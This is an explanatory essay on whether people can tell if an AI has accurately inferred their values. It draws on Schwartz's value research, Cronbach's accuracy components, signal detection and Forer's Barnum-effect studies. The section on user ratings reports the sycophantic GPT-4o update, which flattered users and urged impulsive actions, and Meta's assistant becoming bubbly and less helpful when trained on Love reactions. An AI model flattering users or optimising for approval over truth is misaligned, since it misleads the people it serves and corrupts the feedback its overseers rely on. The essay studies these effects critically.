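# Can People Reliably Judge Whether an AI Has Understood Their Values?

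## What it means for an AI to understand a person's values

Value inference means finding out what a person treats as important in life from what they say or do. Friends and therapists do it, and so do AI chatbots, some of which remember their users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on all of a user's past conversations and will say what it remembers about them if asked. Android Authority (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new memory system that updates its entries over time. OpenAI says the system includes a summary page where users can read the highlights of what ChatGPT remembers about them and correct it.

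Suppose a woman has talked to such a chatbot for a year, mostly about her job, her parents and whether to move abroad. She then asks it what matters most to her. The chatbot replies that she puts her independence first and cares more about security than she lets on. She says this is exactly right.

The chatbot may have understood her correctly, but her agreement doesn't establish this, because she could have given the same reply for other reasons. The description might suit almost anyone, or it might have flattered her. She might also never have put her values into words before, and so accepted the first wording she was offered.

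### Values, preferences and beliefs

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security or independence. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates current research on the subject, defined values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a person's life. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) add that people hold them in a fairly enduring order of importance and act on trade-offs among them. A preference is narrower: the choice of one option over another in a given case, such as a small flat near work over a larger one further out. A belief concerns what is true, for instance that rents will rise next year. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, separate the three along the same lines. (Schwartz's own usage is less tidy, since he counts values as beliefs too, namely beliefs about how important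 a goal is.)

A single preference is weak evidence about the value behind it. Two people who value security equally may choose different flats because only one of them expects rents to rise. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of survey respondents who pick "protecting freedom of speech" as their country's most important goal. Most of them presumably value openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might pick it too. Schwartz also cites evidence that the number of "materialists" in one widely used survey changes substantially when researchers replace an item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs. The answers depended on inflation and unemployment as well as any lasting value.

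A chatbot faces the same difficulty with messier information, because users express many preferences and passing reactions in their messages but rarely rank their goals.

### How psychologists measure values

Schwartz's current theory distinguishes 19 values, which he arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, usually conflict. The circle has four broad regions, and three values sit on a border between two of them.

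| Region | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring for the people close to one; being dependable towards them; tolerance; equality and justice for all; protecting nature |
| Conservation | Tradition; personal security; security of society; keeping to rules; not upsetting others |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power over people; power through money and resources |
| Openness to change | Freedom of thought; freedom of action; stimulation |
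| On a border | Humility (self-transcendence and conservation); face, or protecting one's public image (conservation and self-enhancement); hedonism (self-enhancement and openness) |

Researchers measure all 19 with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item is one sentence about an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how much this person is like them from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that the items never use the word "value" because asking people to rate abstract words like "equality" presupposes that they have already worked out their values and can report them, while someone who has never done so may still recognise herself in a portrait.

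A person's raw score for a value is the mean of her three answers. People use the scale differently, though, and some call almost every portrait "like me". Researchers correct for this by centring:

centred score = mean of the value's 3 items − mean of all 57 items

Suppose two people both answer 5, 5 and 6 to the items on personal security, so each has a mean of 5.33. One averages 4.20 over the whole questionnaire, so her centred score is +1.13, and security ranks well above most of her other concerns. The other averages 5.30, so his centred score is +0.03, and security matters about as much to him as his values do on average. Because every value has the same number of items, a person's 19 centred scores always add up to zero. They express the person's priorities but not whether that person cares more about everything than other people do.

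Those priorities are often similar from person to person. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, mostly convenience samples. In the median group, the average centred score was +0.79 for caring for the people close to one, +0.60 for freedom of action and −1.40 for power over people. A chatbot that knew nothing about a user could therefore tell her that she is devoted to the people close to her, likes to make her own decisions and doesn't like ordering others about, and it would have a good chance of being right.

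The questionnaire measures values imperfectly. Scores on the three items for each value should rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 the more closely they do, averaged 0.70 across the 19 values and was only 0.47 for humility. The answers are also self-reports, and Schwartz raised the concern that they might be lip service. In response, he cites studies from nearly twenty countries, most of which used his earlier questionnaires, where value scores correlated as expected with behavior such as voting, consumer purchases, and doctors' choice of specialty. These studies are good evidence that the scores are meaningful across a population, but they don't establish that any one person's profile is accurate.

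### Describing, deciding and giving reasons

Someone who says an AI understands her values may mean that it has any of three abilities. The AI might describe the values, as the chatbot did when it put independence first. It might decide as she would, for example when answering a job offer on her behalf. Or it might give reasons based on evidence, such as the messages in which she turned down a promotion that came with a stricter boss. Yun and colleagues call these abilities extraction, embodiment and explanation, and they built VAPT, the toolkit for their month-long chatbot study, around them.

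An AI can have one of these abilities and lack the others. A system with the woman's PVQ-RR scores could list her priorities and still wrongly predict her decision about the job offer, because that decision also depends on her father's health and what she believes about the company. A film recommender can predict choices without any description of its user's values. Reasons need the most care, because a language model can write a persuasive justification for a mistaken description. It can also guess a correct description from someone's age and occupation, then present the guess as insight. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the "rhetorical force" of an explanation may sway users regardless of how accurately it reflects the model's workings.

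Testing these abilities doesn't require deciding whether the AI has conscious understanding. Each test compares something the system produces with something about the person: a description with her questionnaire, a predicted decision with the one she makes, or a cited reason with what she wrote. The result is the same whether or not the system experiences anything. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) borrows the philosopher Don Ihde's example of a thermometer, which gives the temperature without feeling warmth. Consciousness doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since people can misjudge what a sibling likes for years. A reader who thinks that real understanding requires experience can replace "understand" with "represent accurately" without changing the question.

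### Perceived understanding and accuracy

Perceived understanding is how well a person feels, or says, that she has been understood. Accuracy is how closely the AI's account matches her values by some standard, called a criterion, other than that feeling. The criterion can be her answers to the PVQ-RR questionnaire, a decision of hers that the AI has not seen, or the opinion of people who know her well. The questionnaire is an awkward criterion because its answers come from the same person whose judgement is in doubt, and some doubt that people can fully state their values.

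A user's judgment of whether an AI understands her values covers only what she sees. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's memory summary may not include every detail the memory can draw on, so a user who approves the summary has not necessarily approved all of those details.

A person can accept a wrong account of her values or reject a correct one. If the chatbot is wrong about the woman's wish for independence but she agrees with it, she may let it weigh her job offers on that basis or come to see herself that way. If it correctly tells her that status matters to her and she denies it, her correction may replace a true record with a false one.

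A high rate of agreement is little evidence of how often people accept wrong accounts of their values or reject right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 users an account of their values, 80 of the accounts are right, and all 100 users say theirs is right. Eighty of those verdicts are correct, but they don't help distinguish the right accounts from the wrong ones, because the 20 users with wrong accounts also said yes. Users' verdicts are informative only to the extent that users are more likely to accept a right account than a wrong one.

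When a person accepts an AI's wrong account of their values, the mistake is hard to detect afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking among other things for users who had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that were not theirs. They could count a case only when the conversation itself showed it. They found actions of the first kind in 0.018% of conversations, including some in which users sent a message Claude had drafted and then came back to write things like "it wasn't me". They detected no cases of adopted value judgements, but they warn against taking comfort from that. A person who has adopted a mistaken view of what she cares about may have no regret to express.

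### How user ratings enter the system

Mistaken verdicts would be a private matter if they stayed with the people who gave them, but developers collect users' ratings and build on them. In a common method of training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model or reward model, learns to give each answer a score so that the scores predict the picks:

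probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that people prefer it, and a two-point lead means 88%. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used this formula for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They relied mainly on ratings from trained annotators and gave signals from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up reactions, a supporting role because they found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

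If the woman in the example gives the chatbot's description a thumbs-up and the developer trains on that rating, a reward model learns to predict approval for similar descriptions. A later version of the chatbot then writes more of them for other people. No step in this process checks whether the original description was true of the woman. Random errors in people's verdicts would largely cancel out over millions of ratings, but training would amplify a shared tendency, such as approving of flattering accounts.

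In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how strongly training for user approval can affect an assistant. They trained a model to predict whether a reply from Meta's assistant would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They then added this model's score to the assistant's training target, with weights of 0.3 for the score, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test, the assistant received 28% more Love reactions than a version trained without the score. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Han and colleagues also report that too much optimisation for Love reactions produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

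People give love reactions and thumbs-ups for tone and usefulness as well as truth, so these reactions only loosely measure how accurate an AI is about anyone's values. Some evidence suggests they can even be higher when the AI does worse. In feedback data from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, though they acknowledge that users may have really wanted to defer to the AI.

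Ratings also help decide which systems reach the public. Before a launch, developers often run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and compare the reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this went wrong. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on their approval, then began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

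## What a high rating for accuracy can mean

A developer could avoid some of OpenAI's trouble by asking users whether an AI's account of their values is accurate, instead of whether they like its replies, but the answers would still be hard to interpret. Suppose the woman with the job offer rates the chatbot's account nine out of ten. She may have recognised something true of her in particular, or only things that are true of nearly everyone. She may also have rated it highly because it flattered her, because she trusted a system that had read a year of her messages, or because she tends to say yes to most things.

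A user's high rating would suggest that the chatbot learned something from her messages only if she recognized something particular to her in what it said. Other reasons can lead her to give a high rating even if the chatbot learned nothing. For example, the psychologist Bertram Forer's students gave high marks to a personality sketch, unaware that the whole class had received the same one.

### How alike people's values are

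Schwartz had noticed how similar people's priorities are long before his work with Cieciuch. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average ratings of ten broad values from an earlier version of Schwartz's theory. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations and checked the results on schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54. On average, all three groups put benevolence (caring for people one is often in contact with) first and power last. Self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, was always near the top.

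Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations. A correlation of 1 means that two profiles rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The mean correlation for the 13 nations was .92, and the lowest, for Chile, was .80. Agreement was weaker in Africa, where the black samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Ugandan students' ratings correlated at only .57 with those of students elsewhere.

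These figures compare national averages, which hide most of the differences between individuals, so a person's values will usually match the worldwide order less closely than her country's average does. But individuals' values also overlap a good deal. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) drew on questionnaire profiles from 959 Americans, many of them so similar that the researchers tested their method on the 152 that differed most.

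Because of this shared order, the value someone ranks highest may reveal little about them. American students in Schwartz and Bardi's data ranked benevolence (devotion to family and friends) first, as did students in most countries. The Americans stood out in rating achievement 1.7 standard deviations above the worldwide student average and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) 1.7 below it. Teachers in Singapore ranked tradition only seventh out of ten, yet they rated it about a standard deviation higher than teachers elsewhere did.

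### Cronbach's components of accuracy

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when they tried to measure how well people judge one another. In a typical study, judges filled in a questionnaire as they thought another person would. The researchers compared these predictions with that person's own answers and treated a close match as a sign of empathy or insight.

Cronbach (1954) showed in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* that such scores mix several abilities. He split the judge's error on each answer into four parts, each corresponding to something the judge has to estimate.

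| Component | What the judge has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Elevation | How high people's answers are overall |
| Differential elevation | How far this person's answers are above or below that level overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items people in general rate higher or lower |
| Differential accuracy | Where this person departs from the usual pattern, after allowing for her overall level |

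A judge can get a high total score just by using the same part of the rating scale as everyone else, or by knowing which statements are popular.

If researchers centre both value profiles, each profile averages zero, so elevation and differential elevation are also zero. The remaining components are stereotype accuracy, which an AI can achieve by knowing about people in general, and differential accuracy, which requires some information about the person.

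Cronbach tested his method on eight applicants for interviewing jobs at Cornell University. They interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to eight questions, such as how much at ease they had felt. The applicants predicted fairly well which items the group would rate high, but their predictions of how individuals differed mostly correlated weakly with the actual differences. Cronbach warned against generalising from so few people, but he recommended that anyone studying sensitivity to individuals remove the stereotype component from the score.

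### Distinctive accuracy

For whole profiles, this takes one subtraction. The average profile is the mean score for each value in a population. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, discusses how the similarity between two profiles overlaps with their normativeness, meaning how closely each resembles the average. Two profiles can be similar only because both are close to the average. To find out whether they share anything more, researchers subtract the average profile from both and correlate what is left:

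distinctive accuracy = correlation between (AI's profile − average profile) and (person's profile − average profile)

Here is an invented example with five values. A chatbot could have produced the generic AI profile based only on what people usually care about, and the attentive one after it detected something about this person.

| Profile | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Achievement | Power |
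|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Person | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Generic AI | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Attentive AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Person − average | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Generic AI − average | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Attentive AI − average | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Every row adds up to zero, so the correlation between two rows is the sum of their products divided by the square root of (sum of squares of one row × sum of squares of the other). For the raw profiles, this gives:

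generic AI and person: 3.56 / √(3.96 × 4.14) = .88

attentive AI and person: 4.08 / √(4.06 × 4.14) = .995

Both look excellent. After subtracting the average profile, the results are very different:

generic AI and person: −0.15 / √(0.04 × 0.64) = −.94

attentive AI and person: 0.49 / √(0.38 × 0.64) = .99

The generic profile's high raw correlation comes mostly from power, which contributes 2.40 of the 3.56 in the numerator. So the chatbot got most of its score by saying that this person doesn't want to dominate others. It was wrong about what makes her unusual, which is that she puts achievement above security. The average profile would have had a slightly higher raw correlation than the generic one, at .92.

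Despite the −.94, the chatbot has described a nearly average person, not this person's opposite. A correlation ignores the size of the differences, and the generic profile never departs from the average by more than 0.1, although those small deviations happen to point the wrong way. An AI that gave everyone exactly the average profile would have no distinctive accuracy score, because subtracting the average would leave nothing to correlate. Subtraction also leaves small numbers, which measurement error affects more, and people don't answer a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice.

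Researchers also have to decide whose average to subtract. If they subtract the worldwide average from a Ugandan student's profile, an AI that knows only that she is Ugandan could score well. A narrower comparison group makes the test harder. For example, *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared Czech and Estonian participants with people of their own sex and broad age group.

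### How much of the agreement is distinctive

In studies of personality, judges' ratings agree with people's self-descriptions largely because both resemble the average self-description. Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson (2025), in *Who Did I Swipe On?*, asked 196 judges to rate the personalities of 180 online daters from their dating profiles. They used the social accuracy model, a regression that predicts a judge's ratings from the average self-description and from how each dater's self-description differs from it. The coefficient was .44 for the average and only .04 for the differences. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* reports a similar gap, with .64 for the average and .12 for the differences. Judges in that study relied more on the average when a trait was hard to observe. This may be a problem for judging values, since a person's priorities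 are rarely visible.

Jiwa and colleagues also found that the average profile was almost the same as a positive one, with a correlation of .94. Most people describe themselves as more kind than cruel, and calling them kind also flatters them. The same is probably true of values. Schwartz and Bardi explain the similar order in which people rank values by the need of groups to encourage certain values in their members, so the highest-ranked values are also socially desirable. When a chatbot tells a user that she would do anything for the people she loves, the statement is both true of most people and flattering, and her agreement can't show which of these she responded to. Subtracting the average profile removes much of what is common to most people and much of what is flattering.

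An AI's accuracy score can be as misleading as a person's rating. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models set up to answer questions as particular people would. Across 19 studies, they compared the twins' answers with the people's own answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range. For each outcome, they also calculated whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did the same.

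| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .197 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |
| No model, random answers | .629 | .001 |

The model reached 73% accuracy without any information about a person, so an accuracy of 75% is not good evidence that it knows much about her. The 500 answers helped it distinguish between people, but the correlation remained low.

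Some studies of digital twins report much higher correlations because they calculate them within each person, across questions. A twin can score well on this measure by predicting which answers are popular, just as the generic profile scored well on the raw correlation. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation using newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. On a set of decision tasks, the correlations within people were medium to large, while most of the correlations across people on single questions were below .30. Zhang and Ma also found that giving the models information relevant to particular traits improved their predictions of personality, so the models weren't simply repeating the average.

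### Sensitivity and bias

Distinctive accuracy measures how good the AI's account is. How reliable the user's judgment of it is depends on how well she can tell true statements about herself from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, separates this ability from her general tendency to say yes.

The theory assumes that each statement gives her some feeling of fit, and that she accepts the statement if the feeling is strong enough. True statements feel more fitting on average, but the feelings vary along a bell curve, so some false statements feel right and some true ones feel wrong. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average feelings for true and false statements, measured in standard deviations. Her bias depends on how strong a feeling she requires before she says yes. One can calculate sensitivity from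 her answers:

d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose a user accepts 90% of true statements and 80% of false ones. Her d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. A d′ of 0 would mean she can't tell true statements from false ones.

If she reads 100 true and 100 false statements, she accepts 90 of the true ones and 80 of the false ones. Only 90 of the 170 statements she accepts are true, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Her rejections are more informative, since 20 of the 30 statements she rejects are false.

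If 80% of the statements were true, as 80% of the accounts were in the earlier example of 100 users, 82% of the statements she accepted would be true. That is only two percentage points higher than if she had accepted every statement.

Her low sensitivity is a problem as well as her bias. With the same sensitivity but no bias towards yes, she would accept about 59% of true statements and 41% of false ones, and 59% of those she accepted would be true. A second user, who accepts 70% of true statements and 20% of false ones, has a d′ of 1.37, and 78% of the statements he accepts are true. A developer who looked only at approval would see that she agreed with 85% of the statements and he with 45%, and might conclude that the AI understood her far better.

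Trust in the AI and a habit of saying yes mostly affect bias, because they make people more likely to accept any statement, true or false. Cronbach noted that it is hard to tell whether a tendency to say yes to questionnaire items is a passing state of mind or part of someone's personality. Comparing people's responses to true and false statements accounts for this tendency in either case.

Flattery can also lower d′, because the user will accept more of the false statements in particular if they are more flattering than the true ones. Other choices of statements can make d′ misleadingly high. Suppose the true statements say that she loves her family and the false ones say that she longs to command an army. Almost anyone could sort these correctly without knowing her, so a high d′ would be weak evidence that she can recognise an account of her own values. A fair test needs true and false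 statements that are about equally flattering and describe values that are about equally common.

### When knowing the average is enough

A reasonable objection to subtracting the average profile is that it discards true information. If the chatbot says that the woman cares about her family, and she does, then the statement is true, however many other people it also fits.

The average is enough for some uses of an AI. The person in the worked example puts benevolence far above power, as most people do. A chatbot with only the average to go on would correctly predict that she doesn't want a message to her sister to sound domineering. The average is also a sensible starting point for a new user or for a setting that has to be the same for everybody.

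A judge with poor information about people is more accurate if he keeps his predictions close to the average. Cronbach showed that a judge's squared error is smallest when the spread of his predictions equals the true spread between people multiplied by the correlation between his predictions and the truth. Suppose a trait has a true standard deviation of 1 and a judge's predictions correlate .40 with it. If he predicts the average for everyone, his mean squared error is 1. If his predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, his error falls to 0.84. If he spreads them as widely as people really differ, it rises to 1.2, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Cronbach concluded that a teacher who doesn't know her pupils' individual patterns well should probably teach them all in a way that suits the typical pupil. A chatbot that has seen only a few of a person's messages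 is in much the same position.

A generic profile isn't enough when a decision depends on how someone differs from other people. If the person in the example had to choose between a secure job and a more prestigious one, the generic profile would favor the secure job because it ranks security above achievement, but she ranks achievement higher. A generic profile also isn't enough to support a claim that the AI has come to know her. If its account of her values would have been just as good without her messages, that account gives her no reason to let the AI store them or act on her behalf.

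An AI that relies on the average serves people with unusual priorities worst. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had language models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and fill in a personality questionnaire as each user would. The models were GPT-4, which is now old, and three small open models. For openness to experience, which the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was a respectable 0.50. The error averaged about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. For that least open quarter, scores drawn at random from the general population would have been more accurate.

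## Experiments with generic descriptions and decoy profiles

Psychologists have shown that people will rate a description of themselves as highly accurate even when it was written without any information about them. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) recalls meeting a graphologist, who read character from handwriting, in a night club. The graphologist said his method was proven by his clients' agreement with his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded, and he tried something similar with his introductory psychology class.

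### Forer's classroom experiment

Forer had told the class about his own questionnaire, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, which covers things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes. The students asked to take it, and all 39 filled it in. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at newsstands. When he handed out the sketches, he used a quiz due that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

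The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of 4.26. They rated the questionnaire slightly higher, at 4.31. They also marked each statement true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 of the 13. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, all the students raised their hands and burst out laughing.

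Forer used the term "personal validation" for checking a claim about someone by asking that person whether it is right. The fallacy in his title is treating the person's agreement as evidence for the method that produced the claim, which his students readily did. The most critical of them accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to the number of statements accepted. A chatbot user makes the same mistake if she agrees with a few lines about her values and concludes that the system knows her well.

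Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Sixteen of them had given the sketch a 5, and eight of those now remembered a lower rating. Users who are asked later whether they believed an AI's account of their values may therefore understate how convincing they found it.

### Why the statements are hard to reject

Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. A Barnum statement is a description that fits almost everyone but seems personal. The wording of Forer's statements explains much of their success.

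| Statement in Forer's sketch | Marked true by (of 39) | What makes it easy or hard to reject |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" | 38 | One memory of self-criticism is enough to confirm it |
| "You prefer a certain amount of change and variety" | 37 | Any amount will do |
| Disciplined on the outside, insecure inside | 35 | Calm behaviour fits the first half and private worry the second |
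| Sometimes sociable, sometimes reserved | 34 | It covers both possibilities |
| "You pride yourself as an independent thinker" | 34 | It is flattering, and few people think of themselves as followers |
| "Security is one of your major goals in life" | 28 | "One of" leaves room for any number of other goals |
| "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic" | 12 | It is unflattering, and 18 students were uncertain |

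Some of these statements are about values. Wanting change and wanting security lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, yet 37 students accepted the first and 28 the second, so at least 26 accepted both. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since most people want some of each. But the sketch didn't rank one above the other, and a person's value profile consists of such priorities. Forer made a similar point about personality, writing that everyone has nearly every trait to some degree and that people differ in how strong each trait is relative to the others.

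A chatbot can avoid this weakness by ranking the user's values. "You would give up a steady income for a more varied life" is much easier to reject than "you value both stability and new experiences", so a user's agreement with it is more informative.

### What raises acceptance

By the 1980s, psychologists had repeated Forer's experiment many times with variations. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the results in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. People accepted favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones in nearly every experiment that compared the two. In one of these experiments, people with a strong need for approval were especially likely to accept praise and reject criticism.

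People also tend to rate a general description as more accurate when they are told it is about them in particular. Snyder and Larson found this when they told one group that a description had been derived specifically for them and another that it was generally true of people. Several later experiments found the same, although two found only a trend that could have been due to chance.

The source of the description seemed to have little effect on its ratings, although people accepted criticism more readily from someone of high status. When students with no experience gave the description to their friends, 75% of the friends called it good or excellent, and their ratings were not significantly lower than those a psychologist had obtained. Computer printouts did no better than handwritten pages. According to an article from the Center for Inquiry (1991), the effect appears whether people believe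 the description comes from a psychological test, an interview, palmistry or Tarot cards.

A chatbot's account of a user's values usually addresses her as "you" and is likely to be kind, the two advantages that mattered most. The first advantage doesn't depend on how true the statements are. In *Evaluation of Self-Relevant Information* (Davies, 1997), 71 students rated personality statements as more accurate when they were presented as feedback about themselves than when they were presented as items in a test.

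Asking people how unique a description is to them, as well as how accurate it is, may help. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment by Harris and Greene, who gave students generic statements, their real results from a personality test, and the reverse of those results. The students rated the generic statements the most accurate but also the least unique. A developer who asked only about accuracy would have chosen the generic statements over the real results. In other studies, though, people rated the generic description they were given as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may separate accuracy from uniqueness only when a question prompts them to.

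A description can also change what people later report about themselves. In another experiment from the review, students read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and desire for change. Those told they were high later rated themselves higher on a personality questionnaire. If a developer wants to check a chatbot's account against a user's PVQ-RR scores, the user should fill in the questionnaire before reading the account, because the account may influence the answers.

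The basic effect still appears in recent research. Gonthier and Thomassin (2024), in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, gave a short fake test online to 2,269 psychology undergraduates before their first course on psychological measurement. Eighty-five percent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

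### Invented predictions attributed to AI

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, ran a similar experiment in which AI was one of the supposed sources of the predictions. Their 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each then read predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had invented but presented as based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones.

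Participants rated the predictions from 1 to 7. In the researchers' statistical model, favourable AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.10. Astrology scored 0.66 lower, while personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 lower than favourable ones, which puts an unfavourable AI prediction at 3.91, close to the midpoint of the scale. Favourability therefore made more difference to the ratings than whether a prediction came from AI or astrology. None of the predictions were personalised, but participants rated them 0.23 points higher for personalisation than for validity.

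Some people were more accepting of the predictions than others, whatever the source. Those who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the ones from AI. Ten extra points on a 4-to-40 scale of attitudes towards AI went with a rise of 0.4 in the validity rating. We would expect these patterns if trust increases people's bias towards yes. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were harder to convince.

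These predictions were about behaviour, and people might judge accounts of their values differently. A user can at least compare an account of her values with what she knows about herself, but she can't immediately check a forecast of her future investing. No participant received a genuine forecast, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have rated one higher. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) treats the preference for good news as a case of Forer's personal validation and proposes a further experiment on whether such predictions change how people later invest.

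### Are people simply right to agree?

Dickson and Kelly object to the view that people who accept Barnum statements are gullible. People accept many of these statements because they are true, and would easily reject a specific falsehood, such as having one brown eye and one grey. Forer's students were probably right to agree that they sometimes doubted their decisions. Forer wrote that a universally valid statement is true of the individual.

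There is also good evidence that people's ratings depend partly on what they are really like. In *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, Poškus (2014) gave Lithuanian students a 240-item personality questionnaire and, a few weeks later, gave 243 of them feedback. Each student received five statements, one for each of five broad traits, and rated the accuracy of the whole description from 1 to 7. Poškus randomly assigned each student to one of four versions of the description.

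| Feedback | Median rating |
|---|---|
| The student's real results | 6 |
| The same flattering description for everyone | 6 |
| The same average description for everyone | 6 |
| The reverse of the student's real results | 5 |

The students noticed when a description was wrong. They rated the real results about one standard deviation higher than the reversed ones, which is a large gap. But they still gave the reversed results a 5, on the accurate side of the scale, and they rated the real results no higher than the two descriptions that ignored their answers.

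Ratings of single statements were more informative. Everyone in the group that received the flattering description read the same five statements, so differences in the ratings had to come from differences between the students. More conscientious students rated the statement that they were conscientious more highly, with a correlation of .57. The correlation was .53 for extraversion but only .28 for agreeableness, and for openness it was too weak to rule out chance. Forer had also concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of specific statements. A developer would therefore learn more by asking a user to rate each claim in an account than by asking her to rate the whole.

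Even if people judge Barnum statements sensibly, a high rating doesn't show whether an account is personal or generic. If the woman with the job offer gives the chatbot's account a 6, she might have rated the account it wrote for someone else just as highly, but she has seen only her own.

### Decoy profiles

A decoy is a false or borrowed profile that researchers show beside a person's real one. The person has to pick her own without being told which it is. Trust in the AI and a habit of saying yes don't help her choose, because they make all the profiles more appealing. If the AI writes much the same thing about everyone, she can only guess. Forer's students, for instance, couldn't have told their own sketches from their classmates', because the texts were identical.

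*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983; published in *Nature* in 1985) tested whether people could tell their own horoscopes from decoys. Professional astrologers wrote personality descriptions based on participants' times and places of birth. Each of 83 participants then read three descriptions, their own and two belonging to other people. Twenty-eight picked their own, almost exactly the number expected from guessing.

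Carlson realised that this might be the participants' fault and not the astrologers', since people may not know themselves well enough to recognise a correct description. So he ran a second test with the California Personality Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 480 true-or-false questions. Fifty-six participants each saw a graph of their own results and graphs of two other people's. Twenty-five of them, or 45%, picked their own. If all 56 had guessed, about 19 would have been right on average, and 25 or more would have been right about one time in twenty.

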